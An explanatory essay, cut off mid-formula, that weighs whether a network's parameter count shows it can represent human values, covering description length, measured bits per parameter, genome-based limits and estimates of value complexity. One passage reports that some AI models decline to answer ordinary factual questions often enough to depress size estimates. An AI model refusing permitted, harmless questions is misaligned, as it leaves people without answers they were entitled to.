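# Parameter Counts and the Complexity of Human Values: What a Neural Network's Size Does and Does Not Show

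## The argument from size and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which it multiplies with its inputs or adds to them to compute an output. For example, an artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Its three parameters are w₁, w₂ and b. A large language model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has vastly more. OpenAI did not publish the number, but the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective guesses that it is about 1 trillion and compares each parameter to a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells.

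People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans intend, have used parameter counts in an argument about human values. A network's size limits how much information it can hold, and a description of what humans value also takes some amount of information. The size argument is that if a network can hold far more information than the description takes, it seems able to represent human values.

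In the online debates that followed GPT-4's release, a commenter made a version of the argument from size that compared the model with the human genome. If human values come from the genome, describing them should take less information than the genome contains. The commenter wrote that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times bigger than the genome, though the ratio depends on how one measures each. Anyone who traces values to the genome should therefore not be surprised that GPT-4 represents them well, though it would be surprising if a model much smaller than the genome did. The commenter concluded only that it is mildly good news if human values turn out to be less complex than GPT-4.

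Others in the same debates argued in the opposite direction, from GPT-4's abilities to the complexity of human values. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to everyday ethical questions, and one participant placed its understanding of human values at about the 85th percentile of humans. It can also write French and explain chemistry, so whatever part of the network handles ethics must be smaller than the whole. They concluded that human values, at least as an ordinary person grasps them, cannot be much more complex than GPT-4. Unlike the genome comparison, this argument doesn't need a separate estimate of the size of human values, because the estimate comes from the model's performance.

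### Why anyone asked how complex values are

Both versions respond to an older claim that human values are complex, meaning that no short formula captures them. In *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the claim by imagining a programmer who must finish an AI in one go. The AI cannot later learn more about what people want by studying them. Yudkowsky holds that such an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to do acceptably right things.

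The complexity claim concerns the values themselves, written out, which is why the restriction on studying people matters. The same entry, *Complexity of value* on Arbital, a site that explained mathematics and AI alignment, gives a short form of the claim: "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". A "meta" solution would be an instruction for finding out what people value, such as "observe humans and work out what they want", and that instruction might be brief.

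In a standard illustration, someone whose mother is inside a burning building makes a wish to a machine that accepts goals only as formulas. The person asks it to increase the distance between the mother and the centre of the building. An explosion that throws her out of the building would satisfy the formula. But the person also wanted her alive and unburned, and would not have accepted a rescue that killed a firefighter. Each correction adds a clause to the formula, and there are still others that nobody thought to write down.

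Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) offers an account of where all these clauses come from. Natural selection favours genes by a single standard, roughly how many copies they leave, but it did not give our ancestors that standard as a goal, because they had no way to represent it. Nobody conceived of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Inclusive genetic fitness, the modern notion, is harder still to grasp because it counts shared genetic variance within a breeding population, so that a sister is one-half related to you although a chimpanzee shares 95 per cent of your genes. Humans instead have separate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and love of one's children, each of which tended to correlate with reproduction in the conditions where it evolved.

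A collection like that rules out a one-line formula, but it also suggests an upper limit on complexity. Whatever natural selection put into human motives had to pass through the genome, which has a finite length, so the commenter uses that length as the measure. On this reading, human values sit somewhere in the middle of a long scale that runs from a neat equation to a full simulation of many people debating ethics with one another.

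The complexity claim mattered to the alignment debate because it seemed to imply that an AI was unlikely to acquire human values by chance. According to *Complexity of value*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, "a random AGI is highly unlikely" to maximise human values because they are complex. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability across most tasks.) Simple arithmetic supports the point. If a goal takes V binary digits to write down, V coin flips produce that exact description with probability 1 in 2ⱽ. At 100 digits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, the odds are worse than one in a trillion trillion. Training is very different from flipping coins, so the calculation applies only to goals that arise without any steering.

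The wiki entry pairs complexity with fragility, the idea that losing one part of human values may lead to an outcome as bad as losing all of them. An AI that shared every human value except the objection to murder would be a catastrophe, even though its values would take almost as long to describe as the full set. Comparisons of size address only complexity, and the commenter who made the genome comparison explicitly set fragility aside.

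### Bits, entropy and description length

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, two bits distinguish four, and n bits distinguish 2ⁿ. "Bit" also means a physical slot in a computer's memory that can be in one of two states, and such a slot can hold less than one bit of information.

Entropy measures how much information a source delivers on average. For a source whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

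H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per toss. A loaded coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer already expects the result of most tosses. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

The lower figure is the smallest average number of binary digits per toss that can record the loaded coin's tosses and still allow exact recovery. A clerk could record the tosses in pairs, writing 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. Because the most common pair gets the shortest code, the clerk writes an average of 1.29 digits per pair, or about 0.65 per toss, instead of one digit per toss. Encoding longer blocks of tosses brings the average closer to the limit of 0.47. A file that records a million tosses of this coin with one digit each therefore contains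 only about 470,000 bits of information.

Entropy is a property of a source and its probabilities, but the size argument treats human values as a single thing. The usual measure for a single thing is its description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million repetitions of the digit 7 have a tiny description length, since the Python program print("7" * 1000000) produces them and is only 20 characters, or 160 bits, long. A million digits drawn at random almost certainly have no such short program. There are 10 to the power of a million possible strings of that length and far fewer short programs, so nearly all the strings need a program about as long as themselves, some 3.3 million bits.

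A thing's appearance is not a reliable guide to its description length. The first million digits of π look random, yet a short program computes them. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so a program that someone has found gives only an upper limit on the description length. Estimating the description length of human values is difficult for the same reason, and also because we must first specify what the program should output.

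### How a language model gets its parameters

A new network's parameters are random numbers, so its output is noise. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, and the network predicts each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. It assigns a probability to every candidate. If it assigned probability p to the actual next word, its penalty is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one-half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

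Nobody labels pretraining text as good or bad, but it is full of people's judgements. A network can better predict how a film review ends, or what a neighbour says about a man who kept a lost wallet, if it captures something of what people approve of and resent. This is the main reason to think that pretraining might leave a representation of human values in the parameters.

A pretrained model continues text, and the continuation a person wants is only one of many plausible ones. Developers therefore collect preference comparisons, in which someone, usually a paid worker, reads two outputs for the same request and judges which is better. They use many such judgements to train a reward model, a network that takes a request and an output and returns a single numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the output people preferred gets the higher score. Developers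 commonly start with a copy of a pretrained language model, so the reward model begins with whatever that model learned in pretraining.

In the next stage, the reward model's scores stand in for human judgments, so no human has to read each output. The language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The final system's behavior therefore depends on at least two sets of parameters, the reward model's and the language model's. A claim that "the network" represents human values could be about either model.

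### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the reasoning from a network's size to a well-behaved system looks like this:

1. The network holds N bits.
2. Human values take V bits to describe.
3. N exceeds V, so some setting of the parameters represents human values.
4. Training finds such a setting.
5. The reward model, or the goals of the system that it helps to train, use that representation.

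The first three steps concern capacity, and the size argument proper ends with the third. In the first step, N can mean either the network's nominal size or its storage capacity. The nominal size is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, which is the size of the file. The storage capacity is the most information about its training data that a trained network turns out to hold. The loaded coin example shows that a file's length and the information in it can differ. In the second step, V is a description length, and the genome comparison is one way to set an upper limit on it.

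The third step moves from amounts of information to functions. It concerns representational capacity, the set of functions that a network could compute under some setting of its parameters, whether or not any training procedure would ever find that setting. This makes the step a weak claim, because a network with a trillion parameters has an enormous number of possible settings and only one of them needs to work.

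Steps four and five do not follow from the first three. A blank disk with room for every novel in a library contains none of them. The fourth step holds only if the training data carries enough information about human values and the training procedure uses that information to find the right setting rather than another that fits the data equally well. Neither N nor V includes any information about the data or the procedure.

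The fifth step needs another kind of support, because a system can represent a set of values accurately but act on different ones. For example, many people understand that sexual desire exists because it led their ancestors to reproduce. This knowledge does not change their desire, and they still use contraception.

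## Converting parameters to bits

A network's nominal size in bits is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, therefore has a file of 8 billion × 16 = 128 billion bits. At 8 bits to the byte, that is 16 gigabytes (GB).

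This figure is only a ceiling on how much information the network holds. Before training, when every parameter is a random number, the file is already 16 GB but contains nothing about French, chemistry or ethics. Saving the trained model with 32 bits per parameter would double the file to 32 GB without changing the network's outputs. N in the size argument should be the network's storage capacity instead. No formula gives this number for a large language model, so researchers have measured it on small ones.

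### Memorising random strings

Memorisation is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model can predict much of that text without having memorised it. A model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised the answer, or it may have learned to multiply. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens (words or pieces of words that a model processes as single items), drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 with every token equally likely. Since no rule connects one token to the next, a model can predict a string only by having memorised it.

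Random data has another advantage, which is that its information content is known exactly. A choice among 2,048 equally likely tokens carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. For a whole dataset,

entropy = number of strings × tokens per string × log₂(vocabulary size).

Random strings almost never have a shorter description, which makes them a fair match for V, itself the length of a shortest description.

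After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the dataset with the model's help. Each token costs the same number of bits as its penalty in pretraining. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary and pays the full 11 bits for each token, while a model that knows a string by heart pays almost nothing. The saving measures what the model has stored:

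memorised bits = entropy of the dataset − total code length under the model.

For example, one small model with about 660,000 parameters was trained on datasets of 4,096 strings each. When the strings were 32 tokens long, the dataset contained 1.44 million bits, and the model memorised almost all of them. At 64 tokens, it memorised 2.29 million of 2.88 million bits. At 256 tokens, it memorised only 2.44 million of 11.5 million bits, because it had reached its capacity.

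Morris and colleagues found the same plateau throughout their main experiment. They built versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained each version for a million steps on datasets of increasing size and took the most bits it memorised as its capacity. Capacity rose almost linearly with the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models trained at 16-bit precision ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

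Repeating the training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters raised the average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or 9 per cent. Capacity would have doubled if the file's length determined what a network can store.

The 3.6 figure is a lower bound, because gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time, does not always find the setting that stores the most. A better procedure might fit more into the same network. An underestimate does not weaken the size argument, because if human values fit into an underestimate of N, they also fit into the true figure.

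Scale is a bigger worry, because the largest model in the capacity experiment had 20 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model is 400 times larger, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times larger. Using 3.6 bits per parameter for either one assumes that the ratio stays constant as models grow, and Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other data, designs or training methods. They did make one indirect check on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used its estimated capacity to predict how reliably an observer could tell whether a passage had been in the training data, and the results came within four percentage points of the predictions.

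### Storing facts that a model can look up

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store in a form it can use later, which is more useful than reciting a string. They invented up to 10 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They then wrote short English biographies, choosing from 50 sentence templates for each attribute so that the same fact appeared in many wordings.

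Each person in these biographies had one of 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns. That makes about 212 trillion combinations, so one person's details carry 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also counted the information in the names, but not what the model learned about the wording of the sentences.

The models tested had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the fullest models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models stored fewer bits per parameter when facts appeared less often. The design of the network made little difference. LLaMA and Mistral, two later designs, came close to the same figure, as did a version of GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers, where many researchers had thought the network stored facts.

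To test whether the models could use what they had stored, the researchers trained them further on questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could retrieve most of the knowledge, though those filled to the limit lost some accuracy. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the factual knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

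Allen-Zhu and Li also tested quantisation, in which developers round the parameters of a finished model to fewer bits, often so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 halved the file and had a negligible effect on the stored knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, a loss of about two-thirds. Some of that loss may come from the rounding method, since they rounded only after training and suggest that good 4-bit models may need to take the rounding into account during training.

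Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and the network sends each token through only one or a few of them. The number of parameters active for any one token is therefore much smaller than the total, and the estimate in bits depends on which number is used. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts per layer, in which only 8.8 per cent of the parameters were active at a time. Capacity fell by a factor of 1.3 compared with an ordinary model of the same total size, far less than the roughly elevenfold drop expected if capacity depended on the active parameters. Anyone converting such a model to bits should therefore use the total number of parameters and reduce the estimate from 2 bits per parameter to about 1.5.

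### Why the measurements disagree

In the random-string experiment, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, always in the order it saw during training. In the biography experiment, it instead has to link each fact to a name and produce the fact regardless of the surrounding wording. It also has to use some of its capacity to learn English sentences, which the estimate of stored bits doesn't count.

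Learning English probably explains little of the gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models, on data with no English. Each fact had the same form as (Paris, capital of, France) but consisted of three random tokens. Given the first two, the network had to produce the third, and the researchers looked for the smallest network that got every fact right. For datasets of 1,560 facts or more, these networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the figure for biographies. Storing answers to queries therefore seems to take more parameters per bit than storing strings, even when the network has no English to learn.

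Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found with the same formula. They trained small transformers on short equations with random answers and counted only the information in the answer, a single token per equation. So 3.6 is not a fixed property of transformers, and a figure for bits per parameter means little without a description of the task and the training.

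A result from Basareh and colleagues appears to contradict all of these numbers. They found that the number of facts a network could memorise grew exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. A network of width 19 memorised their entire largest dataset, which had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. Excluding one component, this network had only 4,617 parameters, which would mean 152 bits per parameter.

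That is impossible for parameters stored as 16-bit or even 32-bit numbers. The figure is so high because the parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which has one row of adjustable numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. In this experiment every entity had its own token, so the table grew with the dataset. For the largest dataset it held about 316,000 parameters, 99 per cent of the total. With the table included, capacity is 2.18 bits per parameter. The finding about width is real, but it gives no reason to expect a given total number of parameters to store more.

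Their work does support the view that measured capacities are lower bounds. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier researchers had done, the networks had to be considerably larger to memorise the same facts. The required size also depended on the data. Some datasets contained symmetric relations, such as A being B's sibling and B being A's sibling. With enough tuning, smaller networks could memorise these datasets, because the second fact in each pair added no information.

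### Where the remaining bits go

A parameter stored in 16 bits holds at most about 3.6 bits of training data in these experiments, which leaves about 12.4 bits to account for. One possible explanation is that many different files describe the same function. A hidden unit is an artificial neuron whose output feeds other neurons instead of leaving the network. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Some of the file's bits therefore record an order that has no effect.

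The size of this waste is easy to calculate. A layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096! possible orders, where 4,096! means 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1. Recording one of them takes log₂(4,096!) bits. For large n, Stirling's approximation gives

log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.4427n + ½ log₂(2πn),

which comes to 49,152 − 5,909 + 7, or about 43,000 bits. If each unit has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing connections, the layer has 33.6 million parameters. The waste is then about 0.0013 bits per parameter, one ten-thousandth of the gap. Reordering is not the cause.

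An older result about a much simpler network is more helpful. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and no otherwise. When the number of weights, n, is large, a perceptron can learn random yes-or-no answers to about 2n random inputs before it abruptly fails. Each answer carries one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight. As *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* recounts, Thomas Cover first derived this limit in 1965 with a geometrical argument, and Elizabeth Gardner derived it again in 1988 with methods from statistical physics.

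The limit applies to the best possible setting of the weights, whether or not any training procedure would find it. It also assumes that each weight is a real number with unlimited digits, so even infinite precision yields only 2 bits per weight. This is because each answer the perceptron has to learn rules out the settings on one side of a boundary. After many answers, the remaining settings form a small region where every point gives the same answers, so further digits only pick out a particular point in that region.

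At the other extreme, a weight can take only two values, −1 and +1, and needs one bit of storage. *Neural networks* (2023) gives the capacity of such weights as about 0.83 bits each. Going from one bit of precision to infinitely many therefore multiplies capacity by only 2.4.

Language models are far more complicated than perceptrons, but precision affects them in a similar way. Going from 16 to 32 bits added a third of a bit to each parameter's capacity, and going from 16 to 8 lost almost nothing. Most of the bits that don't add capacity probably store fine digits of the parameters that make no practical difference to the output. This also fits the damage at 4 bits, where rounding starts to remove digits that matter.

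A proof by Tokio Kajitsuka and Issei Sato, cited by Basareh and colleagues, seems to point the other way. It shows that a transformer with roughly √m parameters can memorise m facts, far fewer parameters than any experiment has needed. But to reproduce any possible set of a million yes-or-no answers, a network needs at least a million bits in its file. If it has only about 1,000 parameters, each must carry about 1,000 bits. The proof is about what some network could do with parameters that precise, and ordinary training uses only 16 bits for each.

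### Models of unknown size

Multiplying by 2 or 3.6 requires a parameter count, which the developers of many leading models do not publish. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, runs the conversion in reverse, estimating a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. The method relies on facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. For example, if a model can infer only that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, it needs about 9 more bits to name the year, and it must have stored those bits.

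Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on topics such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and discarded 89 as ambiguous or faulty. To calibrate the test, Li used 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. For the mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score considerably better than the number active at one time, which is consistent with the biography experiment.

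Li's estimates are rough, with a 90 per cent range that extends about threefold in either direction. GPT-4 answered 68.6 per cent of the questions correctly, which corresponds on Li's scale to about 600 billion parameters, with a range from roughly 200 billion to 2 trillion. The guess of 1 trillion that has circulated since GPT-4's release falls within that range.

The estimates are too low for models that decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters, but the later Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

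The calibration also shows that stored knowledge keeps rising with size in models tens of thousands of times larger than those in the random-string experiment. It cannot confirm a particular number of bits per parameter, because Li measured the share of correct answers, not the total information in the network. Better training does not seem to have changed this relationship much. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did not know a measurably larger share of the obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although scores on reasoning tests at a given size rose quickly over the same period.

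The figure of 2 bits per parameter suits the size argument better, because a system that represents human values has to apply them to situations described in new words. That is closer to answering questions about a biography than to reciting a random string. But neither experiment tested anything resembling values, so 3.6 is still a reasonable upper end of the range. These figures give the 8-billion-parameter model a storage capacity of 16 to 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 GB of its 16 GB file.

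## The description length of human values

Whether 16 to 29 billion bits is enough to describe human values depends on their description length, V, which nobody can measure by training small networks. Published guesses range from under 100 megabytes to a terabyte, partly because "human values" can mean several things.

"Human values" can mean innate drives, such as a newborn's liking for sweet tastes. It can also mean an adult's values, which include preferences that nobody is born with. Thirty years later, the same baby may be a pastry chef or may have given up sugar. Tests of language models usually concern the judgements a typical person would make about described situations, such as whether it is wrong to eat a colleague's cake from the office fridge. Alignment researchers also use the term for the values people would endorse on reflection, with more information and time to think. The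 chef, for example, might conclude that she would rather not crave sugar.

Innate drives, an adult's values and a typical person's judgements each have their own description length. The genome limits the length of innate drives. An adult's values also include what experience added, and they differ between adults. A typical person's judgements form a function from situations to verdicts, and its length depends on how varied the situations are and how many mistakes one tolerates.

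Reflection is the oddest case. Suppose a program could take people's present values and work out what they would endorse after long thought. Then, apart from a few bits to join the two parts,

length of reflective values ≤ length of present values + length of the program.

The program might be short even if its output would be very long. Arbital's claim that values are complex excludes "meta" solutions like this one. But nobody has written such a program, and different people might not arrive at the same values, so there is no useful number for description length in this sense.

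### The genome as an upper limit

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each position has four possibilities, so it carries at most 2 bits. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium counted 3.055 billion base pairs without the Y chromosome. The Y brings the total to about 3.1 billion, and

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 MB.

A person inherits two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, an essay on how much information it takes to produce a human mind, estimates that one person's genome differs from a reference genome by about 4 MB.

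Innate drives must take less than 775 MB, because the genome also has to build livers and bones, and most of it seems to do very little. Biologists estimate how much of the genome is functional by comparing species. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so functional DNA changes more slowly over millions of years than the rest. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reviews work by Christmas and colleagues, who compared 240 mammal species and found at least 332 million bases of this slowly changing DNA in the human genome, or 83 MB at 2 bits per base. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) had earlier estimated 253 million bases, or 63 MB.

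ENCODE, a project that mapped biochemical activity along the genome, put the functional share much higher, at 80 per cent, because it counted every active region as functional. The preferred definition in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* counts DNA as functional only if selection acts on it, and the paper gives a range of 3 to 15 per cent from evolutionary studies, or roughly 23 to 116 MB. Selection is the better standard for innate drives, since a drive that evolution built and maintained must depend on DNA that selection preserves.

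These lower figures are estimates, whereas 775 MB is an upper limit on the information in the sequence. Comparing species can miss DNA that became functional recently. Ponting cites an estimate that about half of the constrained DNA in placental mammals is specific to particular lineages, and any drives unique to humans would depend on such DNA.

Even the whole sequence is not quite a full description of a person, because a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. A program that grew people from it would also need the rules of biochemistry and an environment for them to live in. One participant in the alignment debates allowed about 10 GB for all of this, including the genomes of enough crops to feed the simulated people.

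### What experience adds

The obvious objection to the genome bound is that people learn much of what they value. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated how far the genome falls short of specifying a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the neuron at the end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Its list takes 8.2 bits per connection, or about 7 kilobytes in all, which would fit in its genome.

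Zador concludes that the human genome contains rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. The 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits are therefore not the description length of a real brain. If every neuron simply connected to its four nearest neighbours, the list would still be enormous, but a single rule would replace it. What Zador's calculation does establish is that the details of an adult brain have to come from somewhere other than a list in the genes, whether from general rules, experience or chance. For an adult, then, the limit is

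length of values ≤ genome + experience + chance events in development + the machinery that runs them,

with each term compressed as far as possible.

*Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* estimates how much information a person gets from experience. A child in a professional family hears about 11.5 million words a year. English text compresses to about 1.35 bytes per word, so ten years of overheard speech come to about 150 MB. The reading for a college degree adds only 5.5 MB. Including 75 to 115 MB for the working part of the genome, the essay's total for adult human intelligence is less than 300 MB.

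That total leaves out most of what the senses take in. The essay argues that everyday physics and adults' conversation contain most of the useful information, and that people can become intelligent without eyesight. This is more convincing for intelligence than for values, which children also pick up from tone of voice and from how others treat them. The total also excludes chance and character traits that could differ without changing basic mental functioning. Generosity and ambition are such traits, so 300 MB cannot serve as a limit on the description length of a particular person's values. Counting speech up to age 25 instead of 10 would raise the speech portion alone to about 390 MB.

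A description of typical judgements could be shorter than a description of one adult's values, because it does not need to record anyone's actual childhood. It could use an invented childhood instead, provided that a person who grew up in it would judge things as most people do.

Learning also means that a simple innate system can produce complicated values. The rule that trains a language model, a penalty for failing to predict the next word, fits in a few lines of code. The trained model fills gigabytes because its parameters store information learned from its training text. A brain may work similarly, with innate circuits that make some sensations pleasant and others painful, and decades of experience that turn those signals into a love of jazz or loyalty to a football club. One guess in the alignment debates is that describing the innate circuits would take thousands of lines of pseudocode.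 At 40 characters per line, 5,000 lines would be 200 kilobytes.

Some participants therefore distinguish human values from the generators of human values. If the generators are simple and the values are complex, a small genome does not contradict Yudkowsky's claim. In principle, someone who knew the generators could run them on data resembling a human upbringing and get human values. Critics reply that people in the Stone Age had much the same genes as people today but lived by different values, so knowing the generators would not settle which upbringing to use.

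### Whether genes can refer to learned ideas

Another argument from the same debates implies that the innate part of human values is much smaller than the genome. Suppose an engineer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, but the engineer cannot know beforehand which parts of the network will encode it, so it is very hard to write code in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it.

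The same obstacle limits what genes can specify in a brain. A person learns the idea of death, and its location in the brain isn't fixed in advance, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and triggers fear. The same is true of thoughts about cheating on a partner, seeking power or being swindled.

However, genes can attach a reaction to a signal whose location is fixed. The eye's output always enters the brain by the same route, so a crude detector for cute faces could connect to it and trigger a pleasant feeling. On this view, the genome supplies some simple detectors, a learning system and its settings. Fear of death and love of family then develop as that system learns from experience.

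People born blind are evidence against one possible reply, that concepts form in roughly the same place in everyone and so genes could specify where they are. Functions are distributed across blind people's brains very differently than across sighted people's, yet blind people also come to care about others. A circuit that depended on the concept of a person being in its usual place would fail in a blind person's brain, so such a circuit probably isn't what makes people care.

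Animal behaviour suggests that genes can nevertheless specify a great deal. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, note that soon after birth a spider can build a web and a monkey fears snakes. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. But a burrowing routine does not require a link to an abstract idea, and even a fear of snakes might begin with extra visual attention to snake-like shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn.

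Genes may also reach learned concepts indirectly. Organisms regulated their energy and avoided danger long before they had complex brains. A newer brain could learn what food is from what relieves hunger, without any gene locating the concept. In imprinting, a newly hatched duckling follows a large moving object nearby, usually its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. The innate detector for large moving objects needs to be right only at that early stage, and it can be far simpler than the learned concept that replaces it.

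If the argument is right, the innate part of human values may take well under a megabyte, and nearly all the detail in an adult's values comes from outside the genome. If these objections are right, the innate part is larger but still smaller than 775 MB. Either way, the comparison between GPT-4 and the genome bounds only the size of the innate part. The commenter who made the comparison did so on the condition that human values come from the genome, which is at best partly true for adults.

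### Short descriptions that take too long to run

Description length counts the bits in a program and ignores how long the program runs, which matters a great deal for the genome bound. To get from 775 MB of DNA to a judgement about the cake in the office fridge, a computer would have to simulate the growth of a human body, perhaps molecule by molecule, and a society for the person to grow up in. It would then have to ask that person about the cake.

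With unlimited computing time, even the genome might be longer than the shortest description of human values. A program could simulate the history of the universe from the laws of physics and pick out the humans. That program might be very short, but its length would not indicate how hard human values are to learn or use.

A language model performs a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, far too little to simulate a person's development from the genome, so it needs a description of human values that it can apply quickly. That description could be much longer than the genome. The participant who proposed the 10 GB limit suspected that a complete account of human values in any practical format would be enormous. A network can therefore have more capacity than the genome but too little to hold a usable description of the values the genome helps produce.

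### Estimates from books and working models

The same participant also estimated, without using the simulation, how much an AI would need to know about people to look after them tolerably well and then learn the rest from them. Zookeepers keep animals alive without analysing their genomes, after reading perhaps ten thick books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine. Those books come to on the order of 100 MB, or 1 GB with good illustrations. A handful of parenting books, some 10 MB, can noticeably improve how someone raises a child, so the participant guessed that everything a parent learns about parenting comes to about 100 MB.

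For a high estimate, the participant imagined 100 books of 1,000 pages each on each of 100 subjects, from medicine to ecology, and arrived at 100 GB, or 1 TB with illustrations. The full range is 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes. A thousand pages of plain text take up about 3 MB, so the 10,000 books would contain closer to 30 GB of text, but this difference is small compared with the range, which spans a factor of 10,000.

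The low estimates depend heavily on what the reader already knows. A zookeeper knows what pain and hunger are before opening a book, and a parent has been a child. The participant allowed for this by assuming that the imagined AI already had a language model, so the low figures are closer to conditional description lengths than to V itself. They also describe a modest standard of care, since animals in zoos survive but do not always live well. The high estimate includes too much, because much of a medical library consists of facts about treating cancer, and an AI can understand that people want a cure without knowing those facts.

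The argument from GPT-4's abilities gives a firmer limit when applied to a model of known size. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model, with 8 bits for each parameter, judges everyday situations as well as a typical person does. Its 8 GB file and the short program that runs it produce those judgements, so their description length is at most about 8 GB. The model answers in seconds, so this limit does not depend on unlimited computing time.

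Using 8 bits instead of 16 is reasonable, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that this rounding barely affected stored facts, although they did not test moral judgement. The true length is probably far below 8 GB, because ethics is only a small part of the file's content. But the measured storage capacity of 2 to 3.6 GB is not a proven limit in the same way, because nobody has shown how to compress the file that far without changing the judgements.

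This limit is more useful for a different network with a larger capacity, or as evidence against the idea that human values would take terabytes to describe at an everyday level of accuracy. It adds nothing to the size argument for the model it came from, because anyone who has seen that model judge well already knows that it can represent those judgements.

In some experiments, a single direction in a model's internal activity, a fixed pattern of a few thousand numbers, shifted the model's behaviour between good and bad across many subjects. Some participants infer from this that human values have a much shorter description. But the pattern works only in combination with the rest of the network. A model probably has a direction for elephants as well, and sending those numbers to an alien who had never heard of elephants would not tell it what an elephant is. The length of the pattern is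 therefore a conditional description length, the amount of information needed to point to a concept that the model already has.

### How accurate the description must be

None of these estimates means much without a standard of accuracy. Suppose a person gives yes-or-no verdicts on a million cases, with both answers equally likely and no pattern among them. An exact record takes a million bits. If the record may be wrong in a fraction e of the cases, the smallest possible size is

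1,000,000 × (1 − H(e)) bits,

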